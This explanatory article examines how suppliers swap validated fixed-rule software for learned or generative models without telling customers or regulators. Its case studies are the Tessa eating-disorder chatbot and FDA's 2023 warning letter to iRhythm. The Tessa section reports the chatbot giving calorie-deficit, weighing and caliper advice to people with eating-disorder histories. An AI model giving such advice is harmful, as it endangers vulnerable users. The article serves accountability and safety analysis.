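# Undisclosed replacement of validated fixed-rule software by generative and other learned models

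## Validated software and what changes when a learned model enters it

Software in hospitals, drug factories, aircraft and offices has often been tested and approved on the understanding that it follows fixed rules. Suppliers have begun to replace or extend those rules with models trained on data. *Silent substitution* means replacing or supplementing validated fixed logic with such a model without telling the customer, the regulator or the user. The clearest case involving a generative model is Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot that began giving generated answers after it had been tested. Other cases involve learned models that only sort or measure, and some involve ordinary code changes that the same checks missed.

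### Validation and change control

*Validation* is documented evidence that a particular version of a system does what it should in its intended use, so it does not cover other versions or uses. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its builders reused Ariane 4's inertial platform in the mistaken belief that the new launcher would be no harder on it than the old one.

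In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its basic text on validating their software is still *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). A later FDA guidance, on computer software assurance, replaces only the section about production and quality-system software. Under the 2002 text, a manufacturer has to show, with objective evidence, that the specifications "conform to user needs and intended uses" and that the software can meet its requirements consistently. Most programs are too complex to test exhaustively, so manufacturers also inspect code, review designs and trace each requirement to the code and tests that cover it. Together, testing and these checks provide a level of confidence in the software but don't prove that it is correct.

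An update puts that confidence in doubt. *Change control* is the procedure by which a developer describes, assesses, tests and approves a change before release, and it keeps the validation claim true afterwards. FDA holds that after any change, even a small one, the developer must re-establish the software's validation status. The developer first determines how much of the whole system the change affects, then does regression testing, which means re-running tests on the parts that the change should not have affected.

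The FDA looked at 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and traced 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, the defect came from a change made after the product first shipped. The figures are old and concern conventional code, so they give no failure rate for learned models, but they suggest that updating software is riskier than first releasing it.

### Fixed rules, learned models and generative models

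A *deterministic system* always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. A *learned model* is a component whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from hand-written rules. A *generative model* is a learned model that composes new text, images or other content instead of choosing from a fixed set. A program trained to label heartbeats as normal or irregular is therefore a learned model but not a generative one, and a reviewer can list all its possible outputs.

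A learned model can be deterministic, though people often treat the two terms as opposites. "Learned" describes where the model's behaviour came from, not whether it repeats. The *Concept Paper* on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes offline learning, where developers freeze the parameters before release, from online learning, where the parameters keep changing in service. A model with frozen parameters is a very long calculation, and repeating it ought to give the same answer.

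Language models often give different outputs for the same input. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at a setting called temperature zero it always takes the token with the highest score, so the choice isn't random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which one frozen model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

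The answers varied because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. A server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. Occasionally the tiny difference changes which of two close tokens is chosen. The "state" in the definition of determinism therefore includes how busy the server is, which no single user can see. When the researchers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same effect in a smaller test, where one prompt was run in five batch settings and the answer in one of them differed from token 58 onward. The test shows that the effect can occur but doesn't measure how often.

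A supplier can make a language model deterministic, but it will run more slowly, though the slowdown is smaller than it used to be. In a separate speed test by Thinking Machines, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 in the faster of two deterministic versions. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text normally, checks it afterwards and rolls back any mismatch. *CoRun* (2026) reports deterministic output from three large models with 15 to 324 percent more throughput than the batch-independent method.

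### Repeatable, predictable and correct

Determinism alone would not make a language model as safe in a validated product as the rules it replaced, because it guarantees only that the same input produces the same output.

Deterministic software can be wrong every time it runs. If a dose calculator should convert pounds to kilograms by dividing by 2.2, but the programmer typed a multiplication sign, it will always record a patient of 154 pounds as weighing 339 kilograms instead of 70, on every machine. That error could kill someone. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) build the same point into a formula in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and score consistency as (2*p* − 1)², averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on each task scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores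 1.

Correctness therefore needs its own measurement, and improving one property does not necessarily improve the others. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, so a new model's greater capability is a poor reason to skip the tests.

Predictability is a separate property. EASA defines it as the degree to which someone can correctly forecast a system's state, and says that missing information and excessive complexity limit it. (Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate.) A frozen model can give exactly the same output whenever it receives the same input and still give an unexpected output for a new sentence. Adding a comma to a question may change the answer, and that change is also repeatable.

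The literature sometimes confuses determinism with exhaustive testability. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) rightly warns that small changes of input may produce chaotic changes of output, but it also contrasts such models with "deterministic software" on the ground that they cannot be tested exhaustively. Most conventional software cannot be tested exhaustively either, as FDA pointed out in 2002. The difference is that an inspector can read conventional code. In a dose calculator, for example, an inspector can find a mistaken multiplication and see that it makes the result wrong for every patient, but a learned model's billions of fitted parameters contain no such line to check.

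### A chatbot with 200 replies

A chatbot that coaches people who sleep badly might have 200 pre-written replies and a set of rules that match each incoming message to one of them. Two sleep specialists can read all 200 replies in a couple of days, remove the bad ones and sign off on the rest. The chatbot can then send only approved replies, but it can still send one to the wrong person, such as a cheerful tip about caffeine to someone who has just mentioned suicide. Because people can type anything, testers can check the matching on only a sample of possible messages. So even before a learned model is introduced, the evidence covers all of the wording but only part of the matching.

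Now the supplier swaps in a generative model that composes each reply. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a discussion paper for an advisory committee, describes products that "provide unbounted outputs for a set of inputs". The specialists no longer have a complete list of replies to sign, so they can only read a sample. If they read 200 randomly chosen replies and find none harmful, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate of harmful replies is below about 1.5 percent. At 10,000 replies a day, that could still mean up to about 150 harmful ones. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, they would have to read about 3,000 replies without finding a harmful one, and those replies would have to answer messages like the ones real users type. The result would hold only for that version of the model.

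Some of the original file survives the swap and some doesn't.

| Evidence for the old chatbot | Standing after the swap |
|---|---|
| Statement of who the chatbot is for and what it should do | Survives if the purpose is unchanged, but "sends only approved text" is no longer a requirement the product can meet |
| Tests of login, data storage and the emergency button | Survive once regression tests confirm that these parts still work |
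| Specialists' approval of the 200 replies | Holds for those 200 texts, wherever the product still sends them word for word |
| Tests of how messages match replies | Lapse, because the matching rules no longer decide what the user reads |
| A trial in which users slept better | Describes people who read the old replies; a reason to run a new trial, not a substitute for one |

The old product's record in service is the hardest item to judge. Littlewood and colleagues worked out how much a good record counts in favor of a new version that is believed to be better. Let *p* be the old system's known chance of failing on a given request, and *c* the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. Before any test of the new system, its expected failure rate could be as high as 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*. If the old system fails once in a thousand requests and the assessor is 99 percent confident,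 that is about 1.1 percent, eleven times the old system's rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent of doubt, because a cautious assessor has to allow that a new system that is worse might fail every time.

This bound is deliberately pessimistic, and failure-free tests of the new system lower it. But Littlewood and colleagues also found that even an assessor who knows the new system is no worse than the old one is wrong to use the old system's reliability as the starting estimate for the new one, because the tests then raise confidence faster than they should. Their analysis also assumes that the system's job and surroundings stay the same, and the job changes when a chatbot can suddenly talk about anything.

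They also warn, in a point that applies to the sleep coach, that a component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the whole system worse if the specification leaves out something the system needs. The old chatbot never discussed doses of sleeping pills because none of its 200 replies did. Probably nobody wrote that down as a safety feature. A fluent model that answers questions about pills, mostly accurately, would meet a specification that requires helpful answers, but it would also remove a protection that nobody knew was there.

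### Three routes of substitution

The simplest route is replacement, in which the supplier deletes the rules and installs a model in their place. Ordinary change control has the best chance of catching this route because the code changes visibly and a test for reply number 37 fails when the software returns something else.

A supplier can also add a model beside the rules. The sleep coach keeps its 200 replies, and only messages that match no rule go to the model. Every old test still passes because the tests use only messages that the rules cover. A developer who looks only at the test report will see no failures, even though the model now generates some of the product's replies. Catching this requires the other half of change control, which is analyzing how the change affects the whole system.

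Rerouting is even harder to see. The clinic's copy of the app still sends messages to the same address and gets text back in the same format, but the supplier has pointed that address at a *hosted model*, which runs on a supplier's servers and which customers reach over a network. Nothing changes on the clinic's side to trigger change control there. The model can then change again without any action by the app's supplier. FDA notes that generative products rely on underlying models that may not themselves be medical devices and "are intended to change rapidly over time". Its 2002 guidance still holds the device manufacturer responsible for purchased software, so the manufacturer must answer for changes that another company makes.

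If the clinic gives fixed-rule software the same input twice in the same state, even one changed character in the output proves that something has changed. A typical hosted model's wording may vary with server load, so a different answer proves little, and an outsider needs statistical tests to distinguish a replacement from ordinary variation.

### Silence towards the customer, the regulator and the user

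A replacement can be undisclosed to the customer, the regulator or the user, so "undisclosed" is too vague without saying to whom. The customer is the organisation that buys and runs the software, here the clinic. The regulator is the authority that cleared it, if there is one. The user is the person at the keyboard. EASA likewise separates end users, such as pilots, from the people who support or maintain a product.

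A clinic that doesn't know about the model cannot repeat its own validation or refuse the update, and a regulator that doesn't know cannot ask for new evidence. A patient who believes that a psychologist wrote the reply may trust it more than if they knew a model had generated it, and has no reason to check it elsewhere.

A supplier may well tell one party about the model and not the others. It might announce the model to the clinic in a release note but file nothing with the regulator, while patients still read on the welcome screen that the advice is "written by experts". Whether this breaks a rule depends on which rules apply, and sometimes no filing is required. A notice can also be accurate without revealing the change. "Improved conversational experience" is true of the sleep coach but would not prompt anybody to retest it. If the model is hosted, the supplier may not know about a change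 either, because the host might not announce it.

### Re-certification triggers and provenance records

A *re-certification trigger* is a rule saying which changes need a new review by a regulator or certifier. Without one, either every change is reviewed, however trivial, or none is. A trigger based on the product's stated purpose will miss the sleep coach, because its purpose has not changed. A trigger based on code changes can miss a retrained model, because all its parameters may change while the code stays the same. A trigger based on the effect on safety is closer to what matters, but somebody has to judge that effect before the review takes place. If the supplier does this, the first decision is made by the party that gains most from a quick release. EASA expects the applicant's change process to start an impact analysis, which determines which safety work the applicant must repeat.

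A *provenance record* lists which components and versions a product contains, where they came from and when they changed. In 2002, FDA already expected manufacturers to keep the approved versions of specifications, code and tests matched to one another. For a learned model, the record also needs to cover the parameters and training data, as well as the hardware and supporting software, because Thinking Machines notes that a change in the hardware or supporting software can alter a model's results. This inventory doesn't show what produced a particular answer, so the product also has to log its own decisions. EASA wants applicants to be able to trace which model led to a given decision. It adapted this requirement from a general European checklist that asked about the "AI model or rules", and removed "or rules" as misleading. But if a sleep coach answers partly from its 200 replies and partly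 from a model, an investigator would want to know whether the rules or the model produced a given answer.

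## Tessa: a tested eating-disorder chatbot that gained generated answers

Tessa's history is much like the imaginary sleep coach's. It was a chatbot for young women at risk of an eating disorder, and researchers tested it when it could send only prewritten replies. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a large American nonprofit, put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year the company that ran the software added a generative model, and NEDA says nobody told it about the change. In May 2023 Tessa gave weight-loss targets to a woman who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, and NEDA took the chatbot offline.

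### The scripted program and its trial

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and Barr Taylor, a psychiatrist at Stanford, led the research. They started from Student Bodies, an online prevention course that uses cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to question harmful thoughts and change their habits. The course worked better with a human moderator. But according to the medical news site MDedge, moderators spent over 45 minutes with participants, which made the moderated course too expensive to offer widely. With a NEDA grant, the team rewrote the course as a series of text-message conversations called Body Positive. The chatbot company X2AI, now called Cass, supplied the software.

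*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, healthy eating, exercise and bingeing. Tessa started the conversations in a fixed order and encouraged users to complete two a week. The program was for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. The researchers screened out those who already had one and told them how to find treatment and reach NEDA's telephone helpline.

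Even this version was not purely a set of rules. X2AI's platform had an algorithm that judged whether a user's message was positive, negative or unsure, and Tessa chose its reply accordingly. Chan and colleagues describe the algorithm only as proprietary artificial intelligence, and call Tessa a "hybrid model" because of it. Whether or not the algorithm was a learned model, it only chose among texts that people had written. The platform also had general functions that the researchers had not built. One responded to signs of suicide risk, another responded to swearing, and a third, which a question mark could trigger, recognised and answered questions.

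The trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), randomly assigned 700 women at high risk to Tessa (352) or a waitlist (348) and followed them for six months. Their average age was 21. In the results below, *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and a negative value favours Tessa. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Outcome | After 3 months | After 6 months |
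|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | *d* = −0.20 (p = .03) | *d* = −0.19 (p = .04) |
| Acceptance of thinness as an ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | *d* = −0.29 (p = .003) | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder | 2.37 times the waitlist's (95% interval 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 times (1.26 to 3.59) |

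The last row is the most impressive, although the intervals are wide. The trial set out to reduce two risk factors, and only one improved. Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist who sat on NEDA's research council, told MDedge that a waitlist comparison makes it hard to know how Tessa would do against another treatment. So the trial supports the fairly modest claim that a scripted course helped young women at risk somewhat more than waiting did.

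### How the scripted replies went wrong

Tessa's prewritten replies could still be inappropriate. Chan and colleagues studied a pilot between September 2019 and May 2020, in which 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 messages. When Tessa asked users to list things they liked about themselves, one wrote about hating their appearance and having no friends. The scripted reply was "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, another user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa praised the user's hard work. Fitzsimmons-Craft later said that Tessa by design "couldn't go off the rails". The design did limit Tessa to approved sentences, but those sentences could still praise a user for not eating.

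Seven members of the team read the transcripts every month from December 2019, which took at most 60 hours over six months. They replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and switched off platform functions that kept interrupting the course. In 26,305 lines of user comments from 10 March 2020 onward, the only errors they found were several minor ones. This evidence is limited because the reviewers had no fixed criteria, did not check whether they agreed with one another, and did not test whether the changes helped users.

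Some changes caused new faults. After the team introduced a system-wide reminder in January 2020, Tessa kept messaging people who had typed "STOP". Chan and colleagues concluded that someone should continue reading transcripts even after a program is "finalized", and that developers should track every change. They also wrote that, if Tessa proved effective, the next step would be to use its conversations to build an AI chatbot. Fitzsimmons-Craft said in 2023 that the team had used only prewritten replies because AI was not ready for this group of people.

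### The upgrade and the early complaints

Cass ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge. *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (Michigan Public, 2023) reports that Cass's founder and chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the company made a "systems upgrade" in 2022 that included an "enhanced question and answer feature". This feature used a generative model. *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (Wall Street Journal, 2023) reports that Cass rolled it out to its chatbots, including Tessa, some time after the February launch, but neither article gives the month.

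The model seems to have been added to the scripts rather than replacing them. In late May 2023, a reporter for Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot* typed "I hate my body" and got no reply, while other people that week got long lists of tips. One of them told Yahoo Life for *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023) that she then asked whether the tips would help her lose weight, and received what sounds like the standard text about Body Positive. Perhaps the new feature took over the platform's old function for answering questions and left the rest alone. That can't be the whole explanation, because a reporter for Wired's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) asked what the program was and got no answer.

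The first known complaint came in October 2022. Monika Ostroff, who ran a Massachusetts eating-disorder charity, took screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose a "healthy" snack such as fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Specialists believe sorting foods into good and bad encourages the thinking they try to undo. NEDA passed the screenshots on, and the text soon disappeared.

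Rauws says that in a second incident, in early 2023, the generative feature gave an answer outside NEDA's guidelines, NEDA notified Cass, and Cass dealt with it right away. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says she doesn't know which incident he means. If Rauws is right, somebody at NEDA had seen a generated answer months before the scandal, but may have had no sign that a model wrote it.

### May 2023

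In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the service and "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, meaning Tessa, though it later denied that Tessa was a replacement. When reporters covered the story in late May, NEDA described the version that researchers had tested. A spokesperson told Gizmodo, "It can't go off script." In a statement to Vice for *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* (2023), NEDA called Tessa "rule-based" and cited its test on 700 women. By then the generative feature had been running for at least five months, so NEDA was citing the trial as evidence for a version that the trial had not covered.

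The news led many people to try Tessa over the Memorial Day weekend. One was Sharon Maxwell, an eating-disorder consultant who is in recovery from an eating disorder. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, then asked for details of the "healthy eating habits" it mentioned. According to Michigan Public, Tessa told her that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

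Tessa also suggested regular weighing and measuring body fat with skinfold calipers, as the New York Times reported in *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023). When Maxwell replied that she had used calipers when she was ill, Tessa suggested where to buy some. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, then received similar advice. She told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and hated her body, and it still recommended recording calories and a "safe daily calorie deficit".

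Maxwell says NEDA at first said on social media that her account was a lie, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots, as Morris reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (2023). NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots. Thompson told VentureBeat that Cass had seen signs of "bad actors trying to trick Tessa". This explains Maxwell's case poorly, because her first question was ordinary and people are likely to ask a chatbot on an eating-disorder charity's website about food and weight.

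Rauws said that the feature drew on authoritative sources, kept to certain topics and told users to consult a professional. These safeguards would not have blocked the advice, because it is standard. Doctors told the Wall Street Journal (*A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders*, 2023) that it could be considered generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but not for someone with a disorder such as anorexia. A reviewer who checked only whether the answers were medically accurate for the general public could have approved them. Like the sleep coach that never discussed pills, the old Tessa had protected its users partly because it could not give such answers.

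### What the 0.1 percent figure means

Cass, the company whose product was at fault, counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 that users and Tessa exchanged over the weekend, or 0.1 percent. The denominator makes the rate look low because it apparently includes users' own messages and scripted replies, which could not have contained generated advice. In the pilot, about two thirds of all messages came from the chatbot. If that also held in 2023, about 0.15 percent of Tessa's messages were unhealthy. If the model wrote only one in ten of Tessa's messages, the rate among the model's messages was 1.5 percent. Rauws nevertheless told the New York Times that the *feature* departed from its guidelines 0.1 percent of the time, which would be correct only if the model had written all 25,000 messages.

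Thompson also said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaints to NEDA. Ostroff's screenshots from October contradict this.

Less is known about the harm that followed. The published conversations come mostly from people testing Tessa, and no published account documents a relapse or medical emergency caused by the chatbot. The head of another charity, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, told the New York Times that the charity's helpline had received calls from people Tessa had badly upset. The evidence establishes that Tessa gave dangerous advice to people with a history of eating disorders, one of whom had told it about that history, and that some users were distressed.

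### Who knew, and who wrote the snack text

Thompson says nobody told NEDA about the changes and that it "would not have approved them". Rauws says the change was part of NEDA's contract. Both can be true, since a contract may let a supplier upgrade its software without announcing each upgrade. The press accounts don't quote the clause, so readers can't tell whether it mentioned generated answers or only general improvements.

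On FinThrive's undated podcast *Healthcare Rethink*, Rauws described Cass's principle of "AI on a leash", under which a professional has approved everything the AI can say, so that it "cannot go rogue at all". He then said that Cass also had newer generative models, which it turned on or off for each customer after discussing how much risk the customer would accept. He thought a nonprofit that only helped people find resources might accept more. The podcast may describe a later practice, but if Cass already worked this way in 2022, someone there decided to turn on the generative models for an eating-disorder charity, and Cass should have discussed the risk with NEDA first.

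The researchers were not kept informed either. Fitzsimmons-Craft had no part in Tessa's current development, and she told Wired that she did not know how the weight-loss advice had got into it. Several days after the shutdown, Thompson was still waiting for Cass to explain how new content had entered "a closed program". The researchers who had validated Tessa could no longer see what it was sending. Cass could see the messages but had not done the validation. NEDA, which had put its name on the service, depended on both. Users had only NEDA's outdated description to rely on.

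The October 2022 snack text is harder to explain. Rauws says that it was "pre-scripted language, and not related to generative AI". Fitzsimmons-Craft says that her team did not write it and that it was not in the program they designed. Both could be right if somebody else wrote the script, which is possible because Cass's platform had its own prewritten functions and the authoring tool made it easy to edit Tessa's replies. One of them may also be mistaken, because the original course had a conversation about healthy eating, and the generative feature may already have been running by October.

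A dated record of versions and replies would have settled this. Cass would have needed to log the time, text and source of each reply (the researchers' script, another script or the model), along with the author, approver and date of each script. An investigator could then have checked who added the snack text and whether the upgrade came before or after Ostroff's chat. Without such a record, the quick removal of the text made the question harder to answer, because the disputed reply was no longer in the running product. Rauws declined to give details of the early 2023 incident, citing user privacy. That is a fair reason to withhold a conversation, but Cass could give the date it switched on a feature without revealing anything about a user.

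### Which check could have caught the change

The easiest safeguard would have been a contract clause requiring Cass to give notice and wait for consent. Thompson says NEDA would have refused consent. Because NEDA's press materials already called the scripted version AI, the notice would have had to say plainly that Tessa could now write answers that no clinician had read.

Renewed clinical review would very probably have caught the harmful advice, since any eating-disorder specialist who saw a recommended calorie deficit would have objected. In the pilot, each reviewer read at least 4,000 lines of transcript a month. If one line in a thousand was harmful, a reviewer reading 4,000 lines would have had about a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one. The true rate before May 2023 may have been lower, because ordinary users probably asked about weight loss less often than the weekend's testers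 did. Still, the pilot's reviews took seven people about ten hours a month in total, which is not much for a service that NEDA was about to rely on more heavily.

The eight scripted sessions would probably have passed a rerun after the upgrade, which seems to have left them in place. But the pilot transcripts contain questions that the old Tessa could not answer. One user asked whether to eat when hungry or to have three meals and two snacks a day, and got a picture of a "hunger scale". Others got some version of "I don't have an answer to that yet." If Cass or NEDA had sent those questions again, a new, fluent answer would have stood out, and a comparison with the list of approved replies would have flagged it automatically.

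Medical-device law offered little protection. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) uses a working definition of digital mental health devices that includes products intended to "prevent a psychiatric condition", which fits Tessa's purpose. However, NEDA promoted Tessa as a "wellness chatbot", and neither the research papers nor the press coverage mentions an FDA clearance. According to the law firm Venable's briefing *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025), FDA had not approved any generative tool for mental health by December 2025, so the version of Tessa with the generative model cannot have had such approval in 2022.

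Tessa was therefore not an FDA-authorised device when it changed, so there was no authorisation to review again. This was normal for the market. Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* notes that most AI tools for mental health were outside FDA regulation in late 2025, although some US states had begun to regulate apps that offer AI "therapy" by then. If FDA had treated Tessa as a device, the researchers, Cass and NEDA would at least have had to settle which of them was the manufacturer and therefore had to assess each update.

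### What NEDA and Cass have done since

Both organisations apologised. Thompson told the Wall Street Journal that Tessa would stay offline until the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) and the university researchers had revalidated all its content. Tessa does not appear to have returned. In October 2026 the help menu on NEDA's website offered a screening tool, a treatment finder and advice on helping someone else, but no chatbot.

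Cass went further into generative models. An undated directory entry, AI Ecosystem's *Cass AI Company*, describes it as a generative AI startup whose coaching is 99 percent automated and available to 30 million people through their insurance or benefits plans. The entry says that 13 peer-reviewed papers have proved the coaching effective. Rauws gave the same number on the podcast when discussing Cass's existing systems, which were restricted to approved replies. If these are the same 13 papers, Cass is using evidence about approved replies to support generated ones, much as NEDA did with the Tessa trial.

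Other developers have continued with both rule-based and generative chatbots. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a rule-based one that is now in public use. Heinz and colleagues tested a generative one in a trial of adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the generative chatbot's users improved more in their symptoms than people on a waitlist. Generated answers may therefore suit some of the people Tessa was built for, provided that someone tests the version they will use.

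## The Zio AT heart monitor: an algorithm changed without a new FDA filing

Unlike Tessa, the Zio AT had FDA authorisation. It is a patch that records a patient's heartbeat and sends suspicious stretches to a monitoring centre. In September 2019 its maker, the San Francisco company iRhythm Technologies, adjusted the algorithm that detects irregular rhythms. iRhythm documented the change internally but did not ask FDA to review it. FDA inspected the company in July and August 2022, and on 25 May 2023 it told iRhythm in a warning letter that the change had needed a new clearance. FDA removed the details of the adjustment from the published letter, so the case cannot be counted as a known replacement of fixed rules with a learned model. It is still relevant because it shows how FDA applied the US rule for changed devices, and that almost three years passed before an inspector looked at the company's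 decision.

### What a 510(k) clears

A *510(k)* is a filing in which a manufacturer seeks clearance for a medical device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. The clearance covers the device and uses described in the filing. FDA cleared iRhythm's system for long-term monitoring of adults who may have symptoms such as palpitations or fainting, and excluded critical care patients.

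Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a manufacturer must file a new 510(k) if it changes a device already on sale in a way that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if it makes a "major change or modification in the intended use". The manufacturer may not sell the changed device until FDA clears it.

The word "could" makes the safety test broad, so a manufacturer that expects no harm may still have to file. One that expects an improvement may also have to file, because FDA counts significant effects in either direction. Otherwise a company could avoid review by describing every change as an upgrade.

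### The letter to file

The manufacturer applies both tests itself. If it decides that a change needs no new 510(k), it writes a memo explaining why, known as a *letter to file*, and can then ship the changed device without sending the memo to FDA. An FDA investigator may ask to see the memo during an inspection, and the company's next 510(k) for the device should describe earlier changes of the kind a 510(k) normally covers. Until such an inspection or filing, FDA may not know that the device has changed.

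FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) recommends that the memo describe the change and the reason for it, compare the modified device with the version FDA last cleared, and give the reasoning in enough detail for an outsider to follow. FDA does not consider a row of "yes" and "no" answers sufficient.

Two FDA principles limit what a company can do with these memos. First, the company must compare each changed version with the last cleared device, not with the version just before it, so a series of small changes can add up to one that needs a filing. Second, if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company must submit a 510(k) even when the modified device passes every routine test.

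Companies and FDA have long disagreed about which device changes require a new filing. FDA first published guidance on this in 1997 and tried to replace it in 2011. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), manufacturers protested that the new version would greatly increase the number of filings, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it by law. On 25 October 2017, FDA issued two guidance documents, one on device changes in general and one on software changes. Neither is binding, but many companies copy their flowcharts into their own procedures.

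### The questions in the 2017 guidance

Under the general guidance, a manufacturer probably has to file if it intends a change to significantly improve safety or effectiveness. Otherwise, it works through separate branches for labelling, technology and materials.

In the technology branch, question B2 is whether the change affects the device's control mechanism, operating principle or type of energy. A "yes" usually means a new 510(k). One of FDA's examples is an algorithm: a manufacturer of CT scanners replaces the method that turns X-ray measurements into an image. Question B5 covers any other change in design, including performance specifications, and has four follow-up questions:

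- B5.1: does the change significantly affect how people use the device?
- B5.2: does it create new risks or significantly modify existing ones?
- B5.3: does the manufacturer need clinical data to validate the new design?
- B5.4: did testing produce any unexpected safety or effectiveness issues?

A "yes" to any of these probably means a new 510(k).

FDA states that this general guidance does not address software changes and refers readers to its companion, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). The threshold for filing is the same, but the questions differ. The last column below applies the companion's questions to what is publicly known about iRhythm's adjustment. The answers are an interpretation, since FDA did not use these questions in its letter.

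| Question about the software change | If yes | iRhythm's 2019 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is its only purpose and effect to strengthen cybersecurity? | Document it | No |
| 2. Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? | Document it | Apparently not, since the aim was better performance |
| 3a. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not already control? | New 510(k) | Possibly, but the details are secret |
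| 3b. Does it add or alter a safeguard against significant harm? | New 510(k) | Possibly, for the same reason |
| 4. Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance tied to the intended use? | New 510(k) | Probably, since the device exists to detect irregular rhythms |

In the companion, FDA also warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and risks stay the same, because the rewrite may affect performance indirectly. A *core algorithm* is one that contributes directly to the device's intended use, such as the alarm algorithm in a monitor. FDA wrote this about rewrites in general, but a company that replaces hand-written detection rules with fitted parameters has surely rewritten the algorithm. It would still have to consider whether it needs a new 510(k), even if it advertised the same accuracy as before.

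A company also can't easily argue that a failure is too unlikely to matter. Software faults tend to be systematic, like the dose calculator's mistyped sign, so FDA holds that the probability of a software failure can't be calculated with ordinary statistics. If a company can't estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone, and the worst outcome for a heart monitor is a missed arrhythmia that kills the patient.

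### The September 2019 adjustment

iRhythm listed the adjustment in a summary of design changes that FDA quotes in its warning letter, FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023). Several words are missing, and in their place stands "(b)(4)", a code for confidential business information. What remains is that iRhythm adjusted an algorithm "based on available data" to improve some kind of performance for events that met some criteria. The summary ends with the assurance that no change to the algorithm "would significantly affect any clinical outcome".

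iRhythm's assurance about what the change *would* do doesn't address the regulation's safety test, which concerns what it *could* do. FDA replied that changing the algorithm could lead to missed or wrongly detected arrhythmias, and that a patient might then be injured for lack of treatment. It held that iRhythm should have answered "yes" to B5, because the change was to performance specifications, and "yes" to B5.3, because only data from patients could confirm that the device still performed as well.

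A hypothetical example shows why FDA wanted patient data. Suppose a monitor reports a pause whenever the gap between two heartbeats exceeds 3 seconds, and it sends too many false alarms because the patch sometimes loses contact with the skin. The maker changes one number in this fixed rule, raising the limit to 3.5 seconds. This reduces false alarms, but the monitor no longer reports a real pause of 3.2 seconds. Engineers can confirm on a test bench that the software applies the new limit, but only recordings from patients can show how often it misses real pauses.

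iRhythm also could not have avoided a filing by running a clinical test and keeping the results in its own records. Under B5.3, needing clinical data to validate a design change is itself a reason to file.

FDA relied here on the general guidance, which explicitly excludes software changes. iRhythm could fairly have objected to this, but the objection probably would not have helped. In one of the companion guidance's examples, a manufacturer enhances an arrhythmia-detection algorithm, and FDA concludes that a new 510(k) is needed because the change affects how many arrhythmias the device catches and how many false alarms it gives. That example concerns life-threatening arrhythmias in intensive care, whereas FDA had cleared the Zio AT for patients who were not critically ill. This difference might have helped iRhythm if it had not also been promoting the device for "high-risk patients".

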